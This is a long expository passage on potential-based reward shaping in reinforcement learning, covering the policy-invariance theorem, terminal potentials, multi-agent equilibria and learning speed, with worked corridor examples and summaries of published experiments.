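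This also means that a potential-based reward can help only learners that learn from the rewards at individual steps. If an evolutionary search starts every episode in the same state and uses the discounted return as fitness, the potential-based reward adds the same constant to every policy's fitness, so it doesn't change selection.

The theorem also explains why rewarding an agent with the optimal advantage leaves the best policy unchanged. If the designer uses the optimal value V* as the potential, the shaped reward for a move is R + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which on average equals the advantage. Mixing the optimal values themselves into the reward, instead of their discounted differences, can change the best policy.

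### What happens with other added rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse result, that any added reward of a different form may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the game. More exactly, if F is not potential-based, there is some transition rule and task reward R for which the best policy under R + F is not the best policy under R. This is easily misread as showing that such an F changes the best policy in every game.

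Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a version of the proof that needs only three states. Take two states s₁ and s₂, and an end state s₃ after which there are no more rewards. Compare the added reward for going from s₁ to s₃ through s₂ with the added reward for going there directly:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

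If Δ were 0 for every choice of s₁ and s₂, the potential Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃) would reproduce F. So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some s₁ and s₂. We can then build a game in which the agent starts in s₁ and chooses between the two routes, with a task reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. When Δ is positive, the direct route earns Δ/2 more task reward, but the detour earns Δ more added reward, so the detour has the higher shaped return. When Δ is negative, the detour earns more task reward, but the direct route has the higher shaped return.

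The corridor bonus of 0.2 for every right move left the best policy unchanged in the corridor, but it can change the best policy in a different game. Suppose the agent can also jump from cell 2 (s₁) straight to the goal (s₃), and the jump counts as one right move. The detour through cell 3 (s₂) collects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 in bonuses and the jump collects 0.2, so Δ is 0.18. If the game gives a reward of 0.09 for the jump and nothing for the detour, the jump is the better choice, but its shaped return is 0.29 and the detour's is 0.38.

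The corridor has no such jump. The converse means that a game can be constructed in which the bonus fails, but the bonus may still work in the designer's own game. For example, the earlier remedy, which adds b for a right move and subtracts b for a left one, is not potential-based at γ = 0.9, but it still keeps the corridor's best policy whatever the size of b.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the game works and can't even rule out jumps between distant states. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that certain transitions are impossible, as in a grid where the agent moves one square at a time but the position of the walls is unknown. They show that potential-based rewards (with a bounded potential) are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies in every game consistent with this knowledge. The result requires that whenever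 two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

The corridor's moves satisfy that requirement, so the bonus of 0.2 must fail for some task reward, even with the moves fixed. It fails when the prize is 0.7 instead of 1. Finishing from cell 3 then has a shaped return of 0.9, but stepping back once and then finishing has a higher return of about 0.909.

A designer who knows both the moves and the task reward can choose from a wider set of reward changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task, and potential-based rewards are only some of them. But to use the wider set, a designer has to know which actions are optimal, or at least enough about them to be sure that the new reward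 won't favour a worse action. Someone who knew that much would rarely need to shape the reward. Potentials are attractive in practice because the designer can skip this check.

### The discount factor and the size of the potential

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) note in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the cancellation works only if the added reward uses the same γ as the learner's discounting. If the designer leaves γ out and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a more natural measure of progress, the agent gets an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) over the correct formula each time it enters a state. It can then repeatedly collect a small reward for being in a promising state.

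Despite this mistake, the corridor's best policy remains best with a potential of 0.25 per cell, but not with 0.5 per cell. The potential of cell 3 is then 1.5, so finishing from there has a shaped return of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Shuttling gives a reward of −0.5 on each step back and +0.5 on each return. Each positive reward comes one step after the negative one and is discounted more, so shuttling forever has a return of about −0.26, which is better than finishing. With γ placed correctly, finishing still has a return of −0.5, but shuttling has a return of −1.5.

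Any potential on a finite set of states is bounded, so the requirement that the potential be bounded matters only in games with infinitely many states. For example, suppose an agent is at position 0 on an endless road with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It can take a prize of 0.5 and end the game, or it can start walking and never receive anything. If γ is 0.9 and the potential at position n is (1/0.9)ⁿ, the potential grows just fast enough to offset the discounting, and every step forward has an added reward of exactly 0. Taking the prize then has a shaped return of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while walking forever has a return of 0, so the best policy with the shaped rewards is to walk away from the prize. A potential that grows more slowly, such as n, would not change the best policy, because 0.9ⁿ × n still goes to 0.

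Without discounting, even a bounded potential is not enough, because the last term in the sum no longer shrinks. Klassen's version of the theorem for γ = 1 assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state where the rewards stop. The corridor doesn't meet this assumption because an agent can push against the left-hand wall forever.

Training software can also break a correctly written formula. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines whether such guarantees hold in modern systems and considers components including reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number is harmless, but subtracting their average amounts to adding the constant bonus per step that Knox warns about.

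### The potential where an episode ends

When an episode ends, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when it ended, and the agent's choices affect both. Grześ gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent chooses the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

A corridor version of this example again includes the worthless second exit to the left of cell 0. The exit has a potential of c, and the goal has a potential of 0. Leaving at once has a shaped return of 0.9c, and walking to the goal has a return of 0.729, so leaving is the best policy once c exceeds 0.81. With c = 0, the exit is worth nothing in the shaped game, just as in the original game.

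Designers can make this mistake without noticing. If they compute the potential from something like the agent's health or its lead in points, the code will return a number for the final position too. In the corridor, a potential of 0.25 times the cell number gives the goal a potential of 1 unless someone overrides it. The correct value also looks wrong, because it subtracts 0.75 from the agent's reward on the winning move.

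Omitting the added reward on the last step does not fix the problem. It removes the effect of the final state's potential but leaves a term for the state just before it. Grześ had proposed this remedy in earlier work and explains in the 2017 paper why it fails. Suppose the exit from cell 0 gives a reward of 0.9, so that under the original rewards, leaving at once is better than walking to the goal for a return of 0.729. The table gives the shaped returns for different ways of treating the goal when the exit has a potential of 0.

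| Treatment of the final step | Walk to cell 4 | Leave by the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of 0 at the goal | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Potential of 1 at the goal | 1.385 | 0.9 |
| No added reward on the last step | 1.276 | 0.9 |

Only a potential of 0 at the goal keeps leaving as the best policy.

The same rule explains the problem with giving a constant bonus c for every move. At γ = 0.9, a constant potential of −10c would produce that bonus. Wandering can have a higher return than finishing because the potential is still −10c at the goal. If the designer sets it to 0 there, the final move brings a bonus of 10c instead of c. Finishing from cell 3 then has a return of 1 + 10c, which is always more than the 10c from wandering.

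Grześ finds an exception for games without discounting in which the agent is certain to reach some goal. All the goals can then have the same non-zero potential, since every policy receives it exactly once. Klassen's repaired version of the row of positions for the bicycle relies on something similar. It subtracts 3 for each step back as well as adding 3 for each step forward, and its only goal has a potential of 9. Policies that never reach the goal do no better there, because every step also subtracts 1 and their total reward falls without limit. The exception disappears with discounting, because a shared potential then favours ending sooner. If the corridor's goal and a worthless exit from cell 0 both have a potential of C, taking the exit at once becomes the best policy when C exceeds about 2.99.

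### Time limits and hidden information

Training episodes often stop because time has run out. Grześ requires a potential of 0 for whatever state the agent is in at that moment, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that continue. Suppose the corridor game stops after three moves and the exit from cell 0 gives a reward of 0.5. The agent can't reach cell 4 in time, so its best policy is to take the exit. If cell 3 keeps its potential of 0.75 at the end, walking there has a shaped return of 0.729 × 0.75, or about 0.547, so the agent gets more by walking towards a goal it can't reach. When the time limit is a rule of the game, as it is here, the state also has to include the time remaining, because cell 3 is worth less when no moves are left.

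Sometimes the designer stops an episode to restart training from a new position, although the real game would continue. Grześ's requirement assumes that the learner gives the last state a value of 0. A learner that instead estimates the rewards that would have followed should keep that state's ordinary potential. In the shaped game, the correct estimate for the last state is its value in the original game minus its potential. The subtracted potential cancels the potential added by the final shaping reward, as it would in the middle of an episode.

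Some programs plan by searching a few moves ahead. If the potential is set to 0 at the end of the search, the added rewards sum to the same number for every sequence of moves, so they can't help the program choose. If the ordinary potential is kept there, a program that looks two moves ahead from cell 0 gives moving right twice a score of 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, and anything else a lower score. The potential is then an estimate of the value of the position at the end of the search, and a poor estimate can cause a poor move. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that, in this kind of planning, the optimal policy is certain to remain optimal only as the search depth approaches infinity.

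Eck and colleagues studied planning under partial observation, where the agent sees only part of the state, as in a card game. Partial observation doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee for a learner. The telescoping sum doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its moves, so it also applies to an agent that sees only its own cards or forgets the previous round. The added rewards change every such policy's expected return by the same amount, minus the average potential of the starting states, so the best policy available to the agent stays the same.

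This is true even if the designer computes the potential from information that the agent can't see, such as the opponent's hand. The added reward will then seem partly random to the agent, which may slow learning. The agent also must not receive its past rewards as an input, because it could infer something about the hidden cards from them and would then learn to depend on a signal that is missing in a real game.

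The sum also cancels if a state's potential changes over time, provided that the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Devlin and Kudenko study such potentials in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

### Games with several players

When several agents learn in the same game, there may be no single best policy, because what works for one player depends on what the others do. Researchers describe such a game as a stochastic game, in which each player has its own reward and the next state depends on everyone's actions. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its return by changing only its own policy.

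Lu and colleagues prove that potential-based rewards leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Each player can have its own potential, as long as it is 0 wherever the game ends. If all but one player's policies are fixed, the other players' moves become part of the transition rule, like the opponent's reply in chess, and the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. By the single-player theorem, that player's best replies are the same with and without the added reward. This applies to every player, so the same combinations of policies are equilibria. The added rewards don't have to cancel between the players, even in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lu and colleagues also extend the converse to games with several players, using the three-state game in which one player makes the choice and the others have no influence.

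Devlin and Kudenko tested shaping on a small coordination game devised by Craig Boutilier, which Grześ also uses. The first player chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. On the safe branch, both players receive 9 whatever they do next. On the risky branch, they receive 10 if they choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. In one equilibrium, the first player takes the risky branch and both players choose matching actions. In another, the first player takes the safe branch because the second player would choose at random on the risky one, making it worth 0 on average. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, since the first player could take the safe branch instead.

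Grześ shows that assigning the potential incorrectly at the end of the game can add a new equilibrium. If the game stops after two moves and the outcome for a mismatch has a large enough positive potential, both players do best with the added reward by failing to match, even though they each lose 10 in the real game.

With correct potentials, the equilibria stay the same, but shaping can still change which one the players reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a potential-based reward has the same effect on certain learners as different initial estimates. Shaping therefore affects which moves a learner tries first. A learner that explores enough can recover from a bad start in a single-player game, but in the coordination game the players also adapt to each other. A higher potential on the risky branch can draw the first player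 there often enough for the pair to learn to match, while a higher potential on the safe branch can make both players settle for 9 before they have practiced matching.

Devlin and Kudenko confirmed in experiments that shaping can change which combination of policies the players finally learn. They also cite two earlier applications in which it made higher-value equilibria more likely. Independent learners are not guaranteed to find the best equilibrium, so a good potential can improve the final result as well as the speed of learning. For the same reason, a poor potential can leave the players permanently worse off, even though it meets every condition of the theorem.

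## How intermediate rewards speed learning

A potential-based reward does not change which policy is best, but the agent may still take a long time to find that policy. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the agent to reach the goal for the first time, usually by chance, and then for the learning algorithm to pass credit for the win back to the moves that led to it. A good intermediate reward shortens both stages, but a bad one can make them much longer.

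### Reaching the goal by chance

An agent that flips a coin for every move in the corridor takes 2 moves on average to get from cell 0 to cell 1. Getting from cell 1 to cell 2 takes 4, because half the time the agent falls back to cell 0 and has to return. Each further cell takes 2 more moves than the one before, so reaching cell 4 takes an average of 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 moves. For a goal N cells away, the average is N(N + 1) moves, which is 10,100 when N is 100.

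That is slow but manageable. If every left move instead sends the agent back to cell 0, as a fatal mistake does in many games, the agent must make N right moves in a row, which takes 2^(N+1) − 2 moves on average. Each extra cell slightly more than doubles this average, because the agent must get through all the earlier cells and then has only an even chance of moving right again. A goal 4 cells away takes an average of 30 moves, and a goal 20 cells away takes about 2.1 million.

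Designers can replace random search with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states the agent has rarely seen. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out that even the best general-purpose exploration methods must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. This is easy with 20 cells but impractical in a game with billions of positions. An intermediate reward can shorten the search by steering the agent away from states it doesn't need to visit.

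After the first win, credit still spreads back only one cell per win if the agent walks straight to the goal each time. With 100 cells, the agent learns nothing about the starting cell until the hundredth win. Grześ and Kudenko say researchers turned to reward shaping because value spreads back so slowly. If every step has its own informative reward, the agent can learn something about a cell on its first visit.

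### The ideal potential and rough versions of it

In principle, the best potential is the optimal value V*, because each move's average reward then equals its optimal advantage. In the corridor, every right move has a total reward of 0, and left moves from cells 0 to 3 have total rewards of about −0.073, −0.154, −0.171 and −0.19. The agent can therefore find the best move by comparing immediate rewards alone.

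To see how much this saves, consider Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and updates it after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose all estimates start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random when they are equal. Without shaping, the estimates stay equal until the first win, so the agent moves at random. With V* as the potential, the agent makes at most one wrong move in each cell, because a wrong move lowers its own estimate below 0, while the right move's estimate stays at 0. The table gives the number of moves to the first win.

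| Distance to goal | Corridor, no shaping (average) | Corridor, Φ = V* (at most) | Wrong move returns to start, no shaping (average) | Wrong move returns to start, Φ = V* (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 30 | 14 |
| 20 | 420 | 59 | about 2.1 million | 230 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 299 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 5,150 |

A designer who knew V* would already have solved the game, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng, Harada and Russell tested such guesses in 1999, in experiments that Klassen describes. Their agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, at a cost of 1 per step and with no discounting. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so they estimated the value of a square as

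Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. One square of progress raises this potential by 1.25, so a move aimed at the goal gains about 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, which cancels the cost of the step. A move aimed away from the goal has an average total reward of about −2. The unshaped reward is −1 in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart until it has learned more about the rest of the grid.

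The agent learned fastest with Φ₀ and slowest with no shaping. Using half of Φ₀ also sped up learning, although it underestimates the number of steps left by half. With it, a move towards the goal earns about −0.5 on average and a move away about −1.5, so the rewards still favour moving towards the goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell used the potential

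Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the five subgoals (four flags and the goal) as evenly spaced, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway to the next one. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t, and between flags the potential doesn't change. This sped up learning, and a more finely tuned potential sped it up further. The flag potential is closer to what many designers do, since it is much easier to list the subgoals of a game than to estimate how promising every position is. It still leaves the agent to find each flag by itself.

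### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora proved that shaping is equivalent to a change in the initial estimates by comparing two Q-learning agents that go through the same moves. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the game's own reward. Write ΔQ for the total change in an estimate since the start of training, and suppose that these changes have been the same for both learners so far. The shaped learner's next correction is α times

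r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′[Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

For the unshaped learner, γΦ(s′) is part of the next state's estimate, inside the maximum, and −Φ(s) comes from subtracting the current estimate, so the total is the same as the shaped learner's. Since both learners start with no changes, their changes always stay equal.

If each cell's potential is 0.25 times its number and α = 0.5, a first move from cell 2 to cell 3 raises both learners' estimates for that move by 0.0875. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives a reward of 0.175, half of which is added to its estimate. The unshaped learner starts with estimates of 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.75 in cell 3. Its target is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is also 0.175 above its starting estimate.

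The two learners' estimates still differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between actions' estimates. This is true of the greedy rule, the common rule of taking the action with the highest estimate except for an occasional random one, and the softmax rule, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. It isn't true of a rule that chooses actions in proportion to their estimates. The proof also requires the potential to stay fixed during training. It applies to a table with one entry per state and action, so Wiewiora left continuous states open. Φ can't simply be written into a neural network, and updating the network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

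In a small game, this makes shaping unnecessary, because the designer can put the same knowledge into the starting estimates. It also explains why the benefit fades, because experience gradually overwrites those estimates. Wiewiora notes that the starting values strongly affect how long the agent takes to find a goal. In deterministic games, optimistic starting values (above the true ones) guarantee that the agent finds the goal in a time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while values that are too low can make the time exponential. Optimistic values work because trying an action lowers its estimate, which makes untried actions look better by comparison. A potential can therefore help even if it contains no information about direction. For example, a potential of 1 in every cell except the goal has the same effect as starting every estimate at 1, and it makes the agent explore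 systematically.

It follows that no potential can be judged without knowing the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With all estimates starting at 1 or at −1, the agent's performance had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but left the agent unable to distinguish a move it knew to be optimal from one it had never tried, since both had an estimate of 0. A starting value just below 0 removed these ties. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but the argument needs −0.01.)

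In the corridor, low starting values can cause failure. Suppose all estimates start at −1, the potential is V* and the agent first moves left, into the wall. The move gives a reward of −0.0729, and repeating it forever would be worth −0.729 in total. That is higher than the starting estimate of −1, so the estimate for left rises, and a greedy agent pushes against the wall forever.

To address this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-final state. Here, adding 1 cancels the starting value of −1. In a neural network, this is much easier than controlling the initial estimates. But final states must keep a potential of 0, so the constant also changes the reward for every ending by the same amount. In a game with good and bad endings, that can push the agent towards the first ending it finds or keep it away from all of them for a while.

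### What theory says about the savings

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure feedback delay by the "reward horizon", roughly the number of moves an agent must look ahead to identify the best first move reliably. They give an algorithm whose learning time is exponential in this horizon and depends on the number of states visited in good play, not on the total number of states. From cell 0 of the corridor, the horizon is 4, so the agent must compare 2⁴ = 16 sequences of moves. With V* as the potential, the horizon is 1, and the agent compares two moves in each cell. The flag potential reduces the horizon to about the distance between flags.

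This explains well why subgoals help, but the exponential learning time applies to an algorithm that tries all short plans equally often. The coin-flipping agent needs 10,100 moves to cross a corridor of 100 cells, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. Laud and DeJong found in a brief experiment that ordinary Q-learning also benefits from a shorter horizon.

Gupta and colleagues prove a more detailed result about the number of samples needed. They assume that the designer supplies a guess Ṽ of the optimal value V*, with V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state for some number β. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, extends a standard method that gives the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions. It makes this bonus larger where Ṽ is high and caps every value estimate at βṼ. If the highest value that βṼ allows for an action is below the state's true optimal value, the agent soon stops choosing that action and stops visiting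 states it could reach only through such actions.

The result is a bound on regret, which is how far the agent's returns fall short of optimal play in total over T episodes. The main term grows with the square root of the product of T and the number of states left after this pruning. The excluded states add a term that grows only with the logarithm of T. If the guess rules out half of the states, the main term implies that the agent needs about half as many episodes to reach a given average regret. A good guess also replaces one factor of the episode length in the bound with the maximum of βṼ, which is much smaller in a long game with a single small prize.

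This guarantee doesn't cover Ng, Harada and Russell's method, which adds potential differences to the reward, whereas UCBVI-Shaped uses the guess inside the learning algorithm. The tests favoured shaping, because Gupta and colleagues made Ṽ by multiplying the true V* by random factors. In these small mazes, shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, so that half the maze was irrelevant. It helped less when the agent started at one end and had only one way to go.

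### Long returns and deep learning

Many algorithms use rewards from several steps at once to pass credit back faster, but this can also cancel a potential-based reward. Suppose the corridor has a potential of 0.25 per cell and an episode times out after many moves without a win. A one-step learner that moved from cell 2 receives 0.175 for going right and −0.275 for going left. A learner that uses the whole episode's shaped return gets −0.5 for either move, because everything except the starting potential cancels.

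PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, usually lies between these extremes. It estimates an action's advantage by adding up one-step errors, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead it looks. If the network's value estimates are held fixed, shaping adds the following to the advantage at time t:

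−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …]

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary shaping reward. At λ = 1, only −Φ(sₜ) remains, and it is the same for every action. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the next state's potential has 5% of the weight it would have at λ = 0, and the rest is spread over later states that also depend on later actions. Once the value network has learned the shaped values, its estimates cancel the remaining shaping terms. Shaping can therefore help PPO mainly early in training, while its value estimates are still poor.

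The most careful comparison in deep learning comes from robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO with λ = 0.95 to train a simulated humanoid to run. The basic reward was mostly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. One version gave these rewards directly at every step, and another used the same quantities as potentials. They ran both versions, and the basic reward alone, ten times each.

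The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher basic reward. Its advantage was that it was less sensitive to badly chosen weights. When Jeon and colleagues varied each added reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned weight, the potential-based version changed far less than the version with direct rewards. With large direct rewards, the robot sacrificed running to hold the rewarded posture. Even at the tuned weights, direct rewards kept its body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' guess, while the potential-based robot ran at 0.639 metres.

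The cancellation in PPO may explain the small gain in speed, but Jeon and colleagues did not test this. The basic reward also gave the robot feedback at every step, so it didn't need shaping to help it find a distant goal. Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it, so the guarantee technically no longer holds. With the learner's discount factor of 0.99, this omission adds an extra reward of only 1% of the potential at each step, though a designer would still need to check its effect in a long task.

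Other robotics experiments report larger gains. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, built a potential from the positions of body parts in videos of people running. After 12 hours of training, their simulated runner was twice as fast as the baseline. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) learned potentials from recorded behaviour, some of it from agents with sensors that the new learner lacked. They used an optimistic potential, an upper bound on the optimal value. They report consistently better results than with no shaping or with other learned shaping rewards. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, normally updates from single steps, so less of the shaping cancels than in PPO. The tasks and potentials differ too, so we can't tell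 from these results how much the choice of algorithm matters.

### When the potential is poor

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a language model's scores of progress as the potential. They write that a poor potential "can only slow learning". To check that the potential doesn't change the best policy, they calculated that policy in a three-state game under four potentials, including a misleading one with values up to 20 times the game's reward. The best policy was the same under all four. This confirms the theorem in one case, but they did not train an agent, and they leave learning speed to future work.

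A badly chosen potential can slow learning severely. With the backwards corridor potential, −0.25 times the cell number, moving left from cells 1 to 3 gives a positive reward, and every move right except the winning one gives a negative reward. An agent that prefers left in every cell and makes one move in ten at random moves right 5% of the time. It takes 152,840 moves on average to reach cell 4, compared with 20 for an agent that chooses each move by coin flip. A learner may happen to go right on its first visit to a cell, before it has formed a preference. After that, the difference between its estimates for left and right shrinks with experience, but an agent that follows the higher estimate goes left however small the difference is.

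A potential that points the right way can also be too large. With γ = 0.9 and 0.25 per cell, the shaping reward for a right move from cell k is 0.225 − 0.025k. In a corridor of 100 cells, this is negative from cell 10 onwards. Left moves earn even less, but an agent whose estimates start at 0 will lower its estimate of the correct move after first trying it, then turn to moves it hasn't tried. In a game with hundreds of actions, that could take a long time. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this potential has the same effect as starting the estimates near the goal at almost 25 in a game with a prize of 1. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has some version of this problem. Because of discounting, a positive potential penalises small enough steps forward, and a negative one rewards small enough steps backwards.

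How much a poor guess matters also depends on the game's layout. In Gupta and colleagues' open grid, the agent could take many routes to the goal, so worse guesses had little effect until they were very bad. In the corridors, it had few routes, and poor values along them slowed it significantly.

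## Rewards that change during training

An added reward helps most before the agent has won its first game and is most harmful later, when the agent plays well enough to exploit it. Many designers therefore change the added reward during training, and the effect on the final policy depends on how they change it.

### Fading the bonus out

The simplest schedule multiplies the added reward F by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0, so the agent trains on R + wF, where R is the true reward. Once w reaches 0, the agent trains on R alone. A Q-learner with a table of estimates can then find the best policy for R from any starting estimates, including those learned with a badly chosen F, as long as it keeps trying every action and its step size doesn't shrink too soon.

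The agent may be slow to leave that starting point. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.3 for every right move, the best policy switches from shuttling to finishing when w falls below about 0.89. But suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, and it happened to step back on its first visit to cell 3. Cell 2 already had a positive estimate from the bonus for moving right, so stepping back to it raised the estimate for left in cell 3 above 0. The estimate for right in cell 3 is still 0 because the agent has never tried it. Once the bonus is gone, each round trip shrinks the estimate for left but never brings it to 0, so the agent keeps shuttling and earns no reward.

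An agent that makes one move in ten at random soon breaks the habit, because 5% of its moves from cell 3 go right, and the first of them wins the prize. But designers often reduce random moves as the bonus fades, and if the random moves stop before the bonus is gone, the agent may keep the habit. Agents trained with policy-gradient methods have a similar problem, because they have to try an action to learn that it is good. If the bonus has cut the probability of finishing from cell 3 to one in 10,000, the agent needs about 10,000 visits to win from there once. If the bonus fades too early, however, an agent that hasn't yet won has no reward to learn from.

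Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, keep the bonus out of the agent's main estimates altogether. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), takes advice in the form of any reward function an expert cares to write. The agent learns one set of action values from the game's own reward and another from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest value of

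(game value) + ξ × (advice value)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The game values never include the advice, although they do reflect it indirectly, because the learning rule (called Sarsa) estimates the value of whatever policy the agent is following at the time.

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a two-by-two grid with helpful advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, and misleading advice, which rewarded moves away from it. The agent found the shortest path in both cases. However, they tried several values of C, which sets how slowly the advice fades, and kept the best for each kind of advice: 50 for the helpful advice and 5 for the misleading advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good could choose a fade that is too slow, which wastes time on bad advice, or too fast, which discards good advice.

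### Changing the potential

A designer who fades a potential-based reward can apply the weight to the potential itself, which then depends on time as well as on the state. Devlin and Kudenko's form for such a reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. On leaving a state, the agent still loses exactly what it gained on arrival, so the sum telescopes as before, to minus the potential that the starting state had when the episode began.

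Suppose the corridor's potential doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 per cell while the agent is in cell 2. An agent walking straight to the goal receives 0.225 and 0.2 for its first two moves. Its third move earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.85, with the new potential for cell 3 and the old one for cell 2. The last move costs it 1.5. The discounted sum is

0.225 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.85 − 0.729 × 1.5 = 0

If the software subtracted the new potential of 1 when the agent left cell 2, the sum would be −0.405. The agent's return would then depend on where it was when the potential changed, and its best policy could change too.

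Stored experience can break the guarantee even when the software scores every move correctly at the time. Many algorithms store past moves and their rewards in a replay buffer and learn from each move many times. Suppose the corridor agent moved at random while the potential was 0.25 per cell and mostly moved right after it doubled. The buffer might then contain old steps from cell 3 back to cell 2, each with a shaping reward of −0.3, and recent steps from cell 2 to cell 3, each with a reward of 0.35. A learner that combines the two calculates that a round trip is worth −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.015. By the recent scores, finishing from cell 3 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so shuttling forever looks better. Shuttling never earned a net reward in any episode. The apparent gain arises only because the learner joined moves from different times into one path, along which the potentials don't cancel.

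The designer can avoid this by storing the game's own reward and rescoring each move when the learner uses it, with the current potential for both states. All the moves then share one potential, so the static theorem applies to them. After each change, the learner's estimates still reflect the old potential until they adjust. A table of estimates has the same problem even without a replay buffer, because it keeps the old score of any move the agent has stopped trying. Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory offers little direct guidance on how changing rewards interact with stored experience or neural networks.

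### Turning advice into a potential

Experts often find it easier to recommend actions than to say how promising a state is. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues claimed in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that a changing potential could express any such recommendation without changing the best policy. They built on a proposal by Wiewiora and others to give each state-action pair its own potential. Setting these potentials by hand can cancel out the advice. If an expert gives moving right a potential of 1 in both cell 1 and cell 2, an undiscounted agent that moves right twice earns an extra reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first move.

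So Harutyunyan and colleagues work backwards from the reward the expert wants. If A(s, a) is the advice, they look for a potential that satisfies

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

on average, where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranged, this is the equation for the value of a policy in a game whose reward is −A. The agent can learn that value function during training, alongside its main estimates, and use the latest version as the potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the shaped action values differ from the true ones only by the potential's initial values. If every potential starts at 0, there is nothing to correct.

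Their experiments looked good. On a 20-by-20 grid, they advised the agent to move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received this advice as a plain bonus got worse over time as it discovered a loop, while the agent with the learned potential beat one with no advice. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, the learned potential led to an average of 9,982 steps near the end of training, compared with 9,511 for the plain bonus and 5,115 for no advice. (They tuned the discount factor separately for each method.)

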